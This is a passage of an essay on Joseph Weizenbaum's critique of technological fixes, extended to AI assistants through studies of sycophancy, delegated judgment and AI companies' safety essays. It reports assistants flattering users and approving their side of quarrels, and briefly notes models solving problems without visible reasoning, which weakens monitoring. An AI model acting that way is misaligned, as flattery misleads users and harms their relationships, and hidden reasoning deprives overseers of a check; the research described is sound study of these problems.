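Believing the avoidance claim can also do harm. Talbot Andrews and colleagues found, in an experiment listed in SRM360's *Facts and Myths*, that anticipating moral hazard undermined efforts to limit climate damage in a geoengineering game. People who withhold a useful fix because they expect others to make less effort may be giving up its benefits needlessly.

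### What the reviewers objected to

Reviewers of *Computer Power and Human Reason* paid little attention to technological fixes and argued mostly about science, human nature and Weizenbaum's manners. In *Schlecht gealtert* ("Badly Aged"), Sarasin (2022) describes the reviews in English-language journals as mixed. The sociologist Robert Bierstedt sided with Weizenbaum's humanism, while the psychologist Robert Abelson found his criticism of technology private and idiosyncratic. Another sociologist, John Crowther, wrote that the book might comfort humanists but offered little to anyone who wanted to use a computer to understand society.

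John McCarthy's "An Unreasonable Book" was the angriest review. To judge by Weizenbaum's reply, McCarthy traced the book's positions to the "new left" and warned outsiders that the book came out of a struggle over appointments and tenure at MIT. Weizenbaum compared the first charge to the way people once used the word "commie" and called the second "bizarre and absurd". He was right that neither charge bears on whether the book's arguments are sound.

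McCarthy also took the book to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied by quoting his own statement that he saw "no way to put a bound on the degree of intelligence" a computer could in principle reach. He had argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns, because a computer does not grow up as a human being. He also denied saying that researchers should give up on a problem they had not solved in twenty years. He had written that it would be wrong to declare something impossible merely because nobody yet knew how to do it.

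This part of his reply matters because readers still often remember him as someone who doubted that machines could be intelligent. They have some reason to misunderstand him, since he also wrote that no computer could simulate a certain kind of human understanding, and Lederberg took him to be predicting that machines would never match human imagination. But his case against technological fixes depends on neither claim, because the schools example assumes that the computer works as intended.

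Benjamin Kuipers, a doctoral student at MIT, thought the book raised important concerns but obscured them with harsh attacks on AI researchers. Lederberg complained that Weizenbaum went after colleagues with selected quotations from twenty years earlier, though he attributed this to enthusiasm. These complaints are fair, and they help explain why computer scientists argued about Weizenbaum's tone instead of discussing what schools and armies were buying from them.

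Lederberg's most serious charge was obscurantism. He thought Weizenbaum had gone from a sensible claim about compassion and judgment to the claim that people can never fundamentally understand the brain. Lederberg argued that such claims could discourage useful research, and gave an example from his own field, genetics. He blamed much of the long delay in understanding DNA, whose structure turned out to be remarkably simple, on the belief that chemistry could not explain how cells reproduce.

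It is hard to know how much that belief delayed anyone, since nobody can rerun the history without it, just as nobody can rerun the history of banking without computers. But Lederberg was right to ask what Weizenbaum gained by claiming that Johnny's brain will remain a mystery. Weizenbaum did not need that claim to argue that people should ask why Johnny is hungry.

### Was the computer weak or powerful?

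Lederberg also noticed that Weizenbaum alternated between belittling what AI had achieved and fearing what it might do. Almost fifty years later, Sarasin similarly called the book contradictory throughout. In his reading, Weizenbaum shows that ELIZA understands nothing and depends entirely on its programmer, then concludes that the computer has power over human reason.

These two ideas are compatible, because a system that understands little can do great harm if officials trust it. Weizenbaum had written in 1972 that the danger depended largely on the properties people attributed to computers. Sarasin recognizes this point but objects that Weizenbaum never considered that people might come to see the computer differently. Some already did by the mid-1970s. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap machines to break the hold of the large ones and their "priesthood". Alan Kay, a researcher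 at Xerox, had presented a design for a notebook-sized children's computer at a conference in Boston in 1972.

Sarasin also answers the argument that the United States built the atomic bomb without digital computers. Such projects relied on many human "computers", mostly women, who did long calculations by hand. Weizenbaum doesn't mention them, or the people whom machines later spared from mindless routine work. This is the same objection from relief, applied to office work instead of a refugee camp. Some of those women may have preferred keeping the work to losing it, but Weizenbaum should have considered whether they did.

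More broadly, Sarasin judges that the book belongs to a conservative tradition of cultural critics who mourn a lost world of direct experience. He cites Weizenbaum's view that the clock had impoverished people's sense of reality. McCarthy had earlier made a cruder form of this charge, accusing Weizenbaum of idealising primitive life. Weizenbaum replied that nobody can reverse history, but that people should still count what they lose through their commitment to technology and try to reduce the losses they find too great. That is a reasonable position, though in the passage on the clock he counts only the losses.

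The Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the sharpest early critic in Sarasin's survey, argued in 1980 that the dangers Weizenbaum described came from the world's power structures rather than from technology, and that appeals to scientists' conscience distracted from this. Lem was in effect accusing Weizenbaum of proposing his own fix, personal refusal, which asks individuals to behave better and leaves institutions alone. Chater and Loewenstein call this kind of remedy "i-frame". Weizenbaum partly met the objection in 1986 by calling on the whole profession to withdraw its help together, but he still relied on conscience to bring that about.

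### The geriatric robot

Weizenbaum's quarrel with Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck dealt more directly with technological fixes. Feigenbaum was a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies, and McCorduck was a science writer. Their book *The Fifth Generation* urged Americans to compete with Japan in building intelligent machines and accused the country's intellectuals of living in a dream world. Weizenbaum reviewed it harshly in The New York Review of Books in October 1983.

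One of the machines in the book was a "geriatric robot" that would look after lonely old people and listen patiently to their stories. In their December exchange with Weizenbaum, Feigenbaum and McCorduck said the robot was an obvious joke and offered to build him a program to help him recognise jokes. They added that his friends in computer science were getting bored because he had been repeating himself for a decade. They also suggested substituting "reading and writing" for the technology in his argument, since these have served plenty of wickedness too. Kevin Kelly later made the same kind of argument against Nicholas Carr, using printing as the example.

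Weizenbaum replied that the joke did not help, because such a robot could and would be built, and it fitted naturally into the world that the rest of the book described. He also repeated complaints about scholarship that they had not answered, including that they had cited a long argument by the mathematician John von Neumann against machine intelligence without saying where he had made it. Weizenbaum had the stronger evidence in the exchange, and he saw that a proposal can be absurd to its authors and still attractive to a buyer. But he did not discuss what to say to an old person who has no visitors and might want the robot.

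### The home-computer forecast

Dertouzos and Moses (1979) reprinted Weizenbaum's 1978 essay in *The Computer Age: A Twenty-Year View*. They presented it as a critique, after nineteen other essays, most of them by well-known computer scientists and economists. Two replies followed it, one by Daniel Bell, the sociologist of the "post-industrial society", and one by Dertouzos. Moses wrote the book's opening essay, which was about the computer in the home.

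Weizenbaum expected home computers to stay rarer than television sets because, as Miller quotes him, their advocates imagined a kind of home that most people did not have. It was middle-class or richer, with a robot to clean the wall-to-wall carpet, a roast in the oven and a computer to help "the mother" pay the telephone bill.

The market soon grew in a way he had not expected. According to Calhoun's *The Microcomputer Revolution?*, Americans were spending more than a billion dollars a year on small computers by about 1980, and sales were growing exponentially. About 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, half did in 2000, and over 90 percent did by 2018, counting smartphones. McCarthy's prediction was much better. In 1976 he argued that the real computer revolution would come when most people had terminals at home with access to the world's public information.

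Weizenbaum was right that controlling a roast would not sell many computers, but he wrongly assumed that his opponents had listed every use. People bought the machines for writing and games, and later for sending messages, and found further uses once they had them. Millions of households bought computers, and many went on to find problems for them to solve, which weakens his complaint that the computer was a solution looking for a problem. It also weakens his proposal that scientists should refuse work with unforeseeable effects, since he could not foresee the uses of a machine that was already on sale.

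The essay's other comparison has held up better. Weizenbaum recalled that Herbert Hoover, as Secretary of Commerce, had expected radio to bring great literature and good English into American homes, and that others later hoped for the same from television. "The technological dream was more than realized", he wrote, but the cultural dream was not. Someone can be right to doubt that a machine will improve people even after misjudging how many will buy it.

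### Who decides what the real problem is?

In Time's *The Computer Moves In*, Weizenbaum said that computers produced a kind of tunnel vision, in which only problems that fit on a computer seem legitimate. He said computer enthusiasts ignored "a whole world of real problems, of human problems", but he did not say who decides which problems are real.

Every cause has causes of its own, and where people stop asking depends partly on what they want to change. Rudolf Flesch asked why Johnny couldn't read and stopped at teaching methods. Weizenbaum kept asking until he reached the military budget, which he already opposed. Johnny's mother might just want him to read by the summer. None of them is making a factual mistake, and calling one answer the "real" problem does not show that the others matter less.

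Johnston points out that people who accept a fix may not notice how its designers, or the companies and governments behind it, have framed both the problem and the solution. The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess thought such framing usually favours existing ways of life. Weinberg himself observed that some of his fixes were unlikely to succeed in a liberal democracy, which suggests the public might have described the problems differently.

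Lederberg did not share Weizenbaum's confidence in identifying dangerous innovations, and pointed out that people could still argue about the case against Gutenberg or Galileo. Buchanan had similar doubts about relying on private conscience. The same caution applies to judging what causes a problem. Weizenbaum argued that choosing ends takes judgment, but that doesn't give his own judgment more weight than that of the people who have the problem.

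So they should have the first say, but asking them whether they want the fix is not enough. A patient whose only option is a chatbot will probably accept it. She should also hear what else the money could buy and be able to choose that instead. If she still prefers the chatbot, a critic who calls her preference an evasion needs better evidence than his own theory of her problem.

### A test for fixes

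The following test extends Weizenbaum's argument, but he did not propose it. It is for an institution about to adopt a fix, and it combines his order of inquiry with the results of the experiments.

1. What is the reform, and who has the power to carry it out? If nobody involved has that power, as at Bangaon, the fix gives them nothing to avoid. They should use it if it helps.
2. How much of the harm does the fix remove? The answer should come from a trial or a count, not from the supplier. A weak fix can justify only a very short delay.
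3. Does the fix use up something the reform needs, such as money, staff or a legal power? It may also use up complaints, if the people who would have protested no longer have a reason to.
4. Has the institution decided on the reform first, with a budget and a date? In the 2019 experiments, this order protected support for the tax without reducing support for the nudge.
5. Can the institution still stop using the fix in a few years? If it has dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work, it probably can't.

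A year or two later, someone outside the institution should check what has happened to the reform. If its budget has shrunk or its date has been pushed back, and officials give the fix as a reason, the fix is delaying the reform. If officials have kept to the plan, or the fix has given them information they needed, the fix is helping.

Suppose a school board wants a computer reading tutor that costs $15 per pupil, and its schools also need more teachers. Buying the tutor would take almost nothing from the budget for teachers, and a trial may show that it works. The board should vote on hiring the teachers before buying the tutor. If scores rise and the board then decides to cut two of the new teaching posts because the children seem to be managing, the tutor's success has delayed the reform. Parents can see the decision in the minutes and object before the posts are gone.

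## Do AI assistants help people avoid their own problems?

Weizenbaum's argument about avoidance mainly concerned institutions such as banks and schools. He believed that individuals did the same, but he never developed the idea or supported it with an example. Later writers have asked whether someone with an AI assistant is more likely to put off apologising to her sister, and they have often drawn on a different part of his work to answer.

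### From institutions to individuals

In The Guardian (2023), the writer Ben Tarnoff adds little to Weizenbaum's avoidance argument. He describes generals and executives who let computer systems decide so that they can continue existing practices without feeling responsible. When he discusses ChatGPT users, he relies instead on the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read understanding into a program's output. He compares it to what Freud called transference, in which patients project feelings about someone from their past onto their analyst.

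The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.*, a 2024 reassessment of Weizenbaum's book, also starts with feelings. It opens with a senior OpenAI employee who felt "heard & warm" after telling ChatGPT about her stress, and who wondered whether therapy was like this. According to the article, Weizenbaum feared that people would become attached to computers and then put the machines' decisions above human intuition. Putting the machines' decisions first is a kind of avoidance, because people no longer decide for themselves. But the article's main evidence is the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who wanted privacy with ELIZA and did not ask it to decide anything.

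David Berry comes closest to extending Weizenbaum's argument. In *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he argues that people first adopted many digital devices to support their judgment, but that these devices are now "short-circuiting" their capacity to reason. He quotes Weizenbaum's remark that "there is all the difference between deciding and choosing". On this view, a woman who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband may reach a decision without having made a choice. Berry argues this from theory and does not study users.

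The ELIZA effect is a mistaken belief about a machine, while avoidance is a failure to act, and either can happen without the other. A man who knows exactly how a language model works can still have it write the message that ends his relationship. If ChatGPT advises a woman to phone her mother, she may do it while convinced that ChatGPT cares about her.

### What would count as avoidance?

In this section, avoidance means using an assistant instead of doing something the problem requires of the person, such as having a hard conversation, making a decision that depends on their own values, or doing thinking they need to do themselves. Asking an assistant for help is not avoidance in itself. An employee who uses an assistant to practise asking for a pay rise, and then asks for it, is facing the problem.

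It is difficult to test whether people use AI assistants in place of dealing with their problems, because people avoided apologies long before chatbots existed, and friends flatter each other too. A study that compares a flattering assistant with a blunt one can show that flattery matters. To show that having an assistant makes people avoid more, it would also need a group without one, and ideally it would check some weeks later whether people had the hard conversation. Few studies have included a group without an assistant, and hardly any have checked back later.

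### Advice after a quarrel

The best-known evidence concerns sycophancy, or flattery by the assistant. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) study a form they call social sycophancy, in which the reply approves of the user personally. A reply can do this even while contradicting what the user wrote, as when someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the assistant answers "You did what's right for you".

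The researchers first tested 11 language models on requests for advice and descriptions of harmful behaviour. On average, the models approved of the user's actions 49 percent more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of cases.

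In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 Americans each discussed a past quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of two chatbots. One was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (quoted in the study's preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Afterwards, people who had talked with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the other group did. They were also half a point less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

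The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a single reply. This may be because it is easier to change someone's mind about an imaginary quarrel than a real one. In messages to the other person, 50 percent of participants who had read an approving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of those who had read a disapproving one.

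One of these experiments helps separate avoidance from the ELIZA effect. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs and told others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. So a program's approval can sway people even when they know it comes from a program. The effect was stronger among people who thought their adviser was objective, and participants often called the flattering chatbot "fair" or "honest". This resembles the experiments on nudges and the carbon tax, in which people gave up the harder remedy partly because they overestimated the easy one.

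The study's main weakness is that it compares approval with condemnation and has no neutral baseline. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot making people more willing to apologise than they would have been on their own. If so, the experiments show that an assistant can encourage apologies as much as prevent them.

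*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports less alarming results from a later experiment, in which 1,099 people discussed conflicts with either a flattering or a neutral assistant. After one conversation, the flattering assistant had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's point of view less. This doesn't contradict the finding about apologies, because people can understand someone's point of view and still not apologize. But it casts doubt on one explanation Cheng and colleagues had suggested, that flattering replies narrow users' attention to themselves.

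### Talking to an assistant instead of a friend

Ibrahim and colleagues also measured something close to avoiding a conversation. They asked 592 people to describe a personal situation and name someone they would normally talk to about it. Compared with people who then discussed the situation with a neutral assistant, those who used a flattering one felt more strongly that they had talked it through enough, and expected to need more effort to make their friend or relative understand them. The effects were small, at 0.26 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. Feeling that one has talked enough is not always bad, since some worries do not need a second conversation.

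The researchers then ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations with a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, and others had no assistant. The conversations covered topics where flattery could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, users of the flattering assistant were almost as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral assistant (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent as much time with other people.

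An earlier trial by OpenAI and MIT can't show that chatbots make people lonely, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Across all groups, people became very slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so, as the researchers point out, holidays or the season could explain both changes.

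People who used ChatGPT more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But they chose how long to talk, and someone who is having a bad month may both see fewer friends and talk more to a chatbot. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the main questions the researchers registered in advance. Those questions were about voice and topic, which the researchers assigned at random, not about heavy use.

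People randomly assigned to discuss personal topics with the chatbot were slightly lonelier at the end than those who could talk about anything, but they were less emotionally dependent on it. If confiding in a machine simply made people need it, we would expect them to be more dependent.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or to play word games, and found no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships after three weeks. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) found that people felt less lonely after each daily session with a chatbot over a week, and on most days less lonely than a control group. Loneliness fell in the control group too, perhaps because the daily questions felt like a sign that somebody cared. Feeling better after a session could be the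 kind of relief Weizenbaum distrusted, but it may also make it easier for a lonely person to call someone the next day, and a week is too short to tell.

### Handing over judgment

Experiments assign people a chatbot and a task, so they reveal little about how often people hand over decisions when nobody is directing them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this behavior in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Claude models, rather than the researchers, classified the conversations and wrote anonymous summaries of groups of similar ones.

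The researchers looked for three risks: the user could form false beliefs, let the assistant's moral judgment replace her own, or leave an action that depended on her values to the assistant. The second and third are close to avoidance as defined above. Severe cases of each occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

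In the summaries, some users repeatedly asked whether they were in the wrong or whether a partner loved them, and accepted the answer. Others had Claude write their romantic messages word for word and tell them how many hours to wait before sending them, then came back for the next message as soon as they had a reply. A few could not decide whether to shower or eat first. Claude rarely forced any of this on people. In the conversations about moral judgments, nearly all users had asked for a verdict.

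Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The researchers found signs that a user had acted against her own values in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. This is probably too low, because most people who regret a message do not go back to tell the chatbot. If all assistants together had 100 million conversations a day, the same rate would mean about 18,000 such cases.

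These messages best illustrate Berry's point about deciding and choosing. But a man who sends a scripted message to end a relationship has still ended it, perhaps after putting it off for a year. He has avoided finding his own words, which matters to the recipient, but he has not avoided the problem. The study can't show what he would have done without Claude, because it looks at single conversations and has no comparison group.

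At work, depending on an assistant is often harmless. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who lose the ability to navigate by the stars once they have satellite navigation, but can still go where they want. Similarly, a programmer who forgets how to write a sorting routine has not avoided anything important. It is different when the thinking is the point of the task, as it was for the school students who solved more practice problems with GPT-4 and then did worse without it. A manager who has an assistant write an employee's appraisal may also skip the thinking that the appraisal was for. Claude users left such actions to the assistant most often in their personal relationships, and next most often in their careers.

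### Flattering advice can still help

The strongest contrary evidence comes from an experiment that did have a group without AI. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and which public policies to support. Each person first said which way they were leaning. They then discussed the decision with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic, or had no chat.

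The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet after using it, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat, which suggests that flattery did not simply harden their views. Their accuracy also improved slightly on questions with a correct answer. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened the convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

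Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 percent had predicted the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that people expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and objections the chatbot mentions. This fits their finding that people who rarely used AI moved less towards the other side. It also suggests that including a comparison with no assistant, which much of the research on quarrels lacks, could make a large difference to the results.

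But deciding how much to invest is unlike deciding whether to apologise. An investor usually wants to know if she is making a mistake, whereas someone who has just shouted at his brother may hope to hear that he was right. The chatbot can point out what the investor has missed because it has the same facts she does, but it has only one brother's account of the quarrel and has to guess at the other's side. The participants also had to make the final decision themselves, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people let the chatbot decide.

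Assistants can also make people face things they would rather not. In 2024 the psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues had people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI that argued against it with specific evidence. On average their belief fell by about a fifth, and the change was still there two months later. In the study of quarrels, most people who read the disapproving chatbot's replies wrote an apology. But both programs had instructions to disagree, and most people who open an assistant after a quarrel have not asked it to.

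### Why assistants flatter their users

Developers train a language model to predict text and then use people's preferences to turn it into an assistant. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, and then train the assistant to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

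Suppose a father writes that he missed his daughter's school concert because of a work dinner, and asks if he did anything wrong. The assistant could tell him that his job matters and that she will understand, or that she was probably hurt and he should talk to her. If raters choose the first kind of answer even slightly more often, the preference model will give it higher scores and the assistant will learn to produce it, even if nobody intends this. The raters judge how the answers read at the time, and never learn what happened between the father and his daughter.

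There is good evidence that people reward flattery. Participants in Cheng's experiments rated approving replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations in which they risked handing over their judgment, but less often than usual when they had acted on the advice and regretted it. A developer that trains on immediate approval will therefore miss many later regrets.

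Approval does not have to lead to ever more flattery, though. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose the best of up to 32 answers to messages designed to tempt an assistant into taking over. The answers it chose were about as likely to show the assistant taking over as answers picked at random.

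Researchers disagree about how much flattery users want. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three assistants, 55 percent preferred to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed a more sycophantic chatbot less than the ordinary one and thought it less useful. The two results may be compatible because the ordinary chatbot already flattered people a lot, while Ibrahim's neutral assistant had all its approving phrases removed. People may want a moderate amount of flattery, roughly what ordinary chatbots already give them. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

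Developers have made some changes to reduce sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it was too flattering, and admitted that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Anthropic studied how people asked Claude for personal guidance in March and April 2026. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). It then added training examples about relationships, and reports that the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and that other kinds of advice also improved.

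This is real progress, and it shows that the technology need not produce flattery. But Anthropic measured it with its own automatic classifier, using criteria such as Claude's willingness to push back, and did not measure whether more people made up with their partners.

Pushing back can also go wrong. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which proposes a training method against flattery, warns that a model may start "criticizing users who did nothing wrong". This would be worst for someone whose partner mistreats her and who already half believes it is her fault. Scales that measure degrees of approval may help developers avoid both flattery and unfair criticism. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) proposes such a scale for replies about conflicts, whereas Cheng's experiments had only approval and disapproval.

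### Which uses fit the critique?

The critique fits best when someone asks an assistant to settle a matter that involves another person, and then does nothing more. If a man asks whether he wronged his brother, is told that he did not, and never calls him, he can tell himself that he has dealt with the quarrel while its cause remains. Weizenbaum accused schools of doing the same with computers. The brother had no chance to give his side, much as Johnny's parents may have had no say in whether the school bought computers. The critique also fits people who run a relationship from a script or ask for permission before every small decision. Such cases are a small share of all conversations, but they could still involve many people.

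Weizenbaum's critique does not fit most uses of assistants, including most programming and looking things up. It also does not fit a person who asks for the arguments against her plan before deciding, or who works out what to say to her mother and then says it. The same assistant, and even the same conversation, can help someone avoid a problem or face it. Someone who has an assistant draft an apology may send it and never mention the quarrel again, or the draft may give him the courage to visit.

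Extending the argument to individuals also changes who is to blame. Weizenbaum criticised institutions whose leaders benefited from a fix while other people lived with the problem. A lonely widower who talks to a chatbot every evening is both the person comforted and the one harmed most if it keeps him from making friends. An outsider who calls this avoidance needs to know whether he would otherwise have gone out or sat alone. The trials so far give little reason to assume he would have gone out.

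## Is AI being offered as the answer to social problems?

The companies that make AI assistants expect AI to bring cures for diseases, faster economic growth and better education. Weizenbaum mocked an earlier version of these claims in the caricature that opens his 1972 *Science* article. The caricature lists benefits, then dangers, then technical remedies, and ends with a plea for more research. Weizenbaum wrote that this plea usually comes with the "more or less subtle assertion" that only computer scientists can guard the world against the hazards of computers.

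### The standard essay in 2026

The heads of AI companies now write such essays themselves. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (2026) called it a must-read, more for its remedies than its warnings. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, set out his company's aims that April in *Our principles* (2026), and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) discusses similar topics.

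All three texts promise great benefits. Altman wants "a future where everyone can have an excellent life". Amodei thinks the economy might grow 10 to 20 percent a year, and expects something like a century of scientific progress within a decade. OpenAI lists help with health, drug development, climate modelling and personalised education.

The dangers are far worse than the data banks and factory unemployment of the 1972 essays. Amodei spends most of his text on them, including AI systems that turn against people, terrorists who use AI to make a plague, dictators who use it to seize power, and mass unemployment. OpenAI calls the risks of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, "potentially catastrophic". Both companies are open about the dangers, but Weizenbaum might still have been suspicious. He wanted computer scientists to be modest in their claims, and a company that warns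 its product could overpower humanity is also boasting about the product's power.

OpenAI and Amodei also make the plea for more research. OpenAI writes that controlling superintelligent systems "requires more technical work". In his earlier essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei asks companies, universities and independent researchers to study how AI models work internally, and mentions that Anthropic is hiring. Altman argues that universal prosperity requires "huge amounts of AI infrastructure", which his company is buying and building.

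But the leaders do not claim that only computer scientists can save the world. They acknowledge the limits of what AI labs can do and call for political action, which the essays Weizenbaum mocked did not. Altman writes that no AI lab can ensure a good future alone, that democratic processes should settle the key decisions about AI, and that governments may need new economic models. OpenAI says the whole field may need to slow down. Amodei supports progressive taxation, perhaps aimed at AI companies in particular, and writes that "the only solution is legislation" because some companies will neglect safety.

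These political proposals have limits. OpenAI wants "minimal additional regulatory burdens" on most uses of AI that is about as capable as the systems of late 2025, and Amodei wants limited rules until there is evidence for stronger ones. He also calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He writes that if one company does not build it, "others will do so nearly as fast", and that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every democracy stopped.

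Weizenbaum met this argument in 1972, when people told him that giant computer networks and speech recognition were inevitable. He replied that anyone who said so must believe either that society had already lost control of its technology or that "if I don't do it, someone else will", which he called thoroughly immoral. His reply does not fully answer Amodei, whose claim is partly factual. Amodei sees no way to make authoritarian governments stop, and he could be right whatever his motives are.

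A substantial slowdown seems more feasible than he suggests, though, even if it would not stop AI forever. In a footnote to his own essay, he writes that export controls on computer chips "appear to mostly just work", and he recommends using them to hold back authoritarian countries for a few years. If governments can withhold chips from a rival, they can at least partly enforce a slowdown, and they could also limit how many chips their own companies use.

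### Using AI to repair what AI does

Amodei's discussion of unemployment comes closest to the old caricature of the computer as a technological fix. He predicts that AI could displace half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He proposes better data on job losses, more philanthropy, companies that look after their staff, and taxes on the winners. He calls all of these "ways to buy time", and hopes that by the time AI can do everything, "we can use AI itself to help us restructure markets" so that they work for everyone.

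This reverses Alvin Weinberg's idea of a technological fix. Weinberg wanted devices to give a society time to change, whereas Amodei wants taxes and other social measures to provide time until a device can help change society. Governments already know many ways to share out wealth, and they mostly fail to agree because somebody would have to pay, though an AI system could certainly work out the effects of a thousand different tax systems. Amodei gives his hope that AI will help only a sentence or two, and he doesn't propose that AI should make the decision.

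He blames many of the risks of AI on our inability to see why a model does what it does, and he would like interpretability to provide something like a brain scan that could detect a tendency to lie or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

Progress in understanding and monitoring AI models has been real but slower than the danger requires. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's researchers have found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely and are turning to safety work that can produce results within 18 months. They can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic uses such tools to monitor its models, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026),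 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, found that the strongest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down their reasoning, which removes one of the easier ways to check on them.

These are sensible things to research, and a company that sells AI ought to pay for them. They count as technological fixes in the 1972 sense because they make the system safer without anyone having to decide whether to build it.

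### Morozov's solutionism

Many people would call the companies' promises "solutionism", a term the writer Evgeny Morozov popularised in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He uses it to mean treating complex social matters as neatly defined problems with technical solutions.

One of Morozov's examples is BinCam, an experimental kitchen bin with a smartphone in its lid. The phone photographed what people threw away, paid strangers checked the pictures for recycling mistakes, and the results appeared on Facebook, where households could compete. Morozov worried mainly that people would recycle for points and lose sight of the civic reasons for doing it, rather than that the scheme would fail. More generally, he argued that some apparent defects of social life, such as inefficiency, ambiguity and the freedom to make mistakes, are worth keeping.

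Weizenbaum usually accepted that the problem was real and asked what caused it. He never doubted, for example, that Johnny should learn to read. Morozov also asks whether the supposed problem is a problem at all, and what people would lose by solving it. The two criticisms can therefore apply to different things. BinCam is solutionist, but it is not a technological fix in Weizenbaum's sense, because it works by changing people's behaviour. ERMA, the cheque-processing machine, was probably a technological fix, but it was hardly solutionist, because a growing pile of unsorted cheques is a clearly defined problem.

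Faced with an AI assistant that writes condolence letters, Weizenbaum would have asked why people have so little time for a grieving friend. Morozov would ask whether the effort of finding the words is part of what makes the letter worth receiving. Altman's belief that AI can help everyone "be happier and more fulfilled" is more open to Morozov's criticism, since people disagree about what fulfilment is. Amodei is more careful, writing that finding purpose in a world with powerful AI is a transition that society has to make.

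### Do organisations start from a need or from the tool?

The large surveys of AI use mostly measure how many organisations use it and what they get from it, which does not settle whether AI is a solution looking for a problem.

The most direct evidence comes from *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024), for which James Ryseff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers. The interviewees often said that a project had failed because business leaders misunderstood or miscommunicated the problem they wanted to solve. In some cases the organisation had cared more about using the latest technology than about helping its users. These findings strongly support Weizenbaum's critique, but engineers have an obvious reason to blame their managers, and the researchers asked them about failures.

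A Danish study suggests that employers and workers both drive the adoption of chatbots. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in late 2023 and 2024. Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83 percent of workers used them, compared with 47 percent where employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, and the chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or hours. Models have improved enormously since then, so the estimate of time saved may be out of date.

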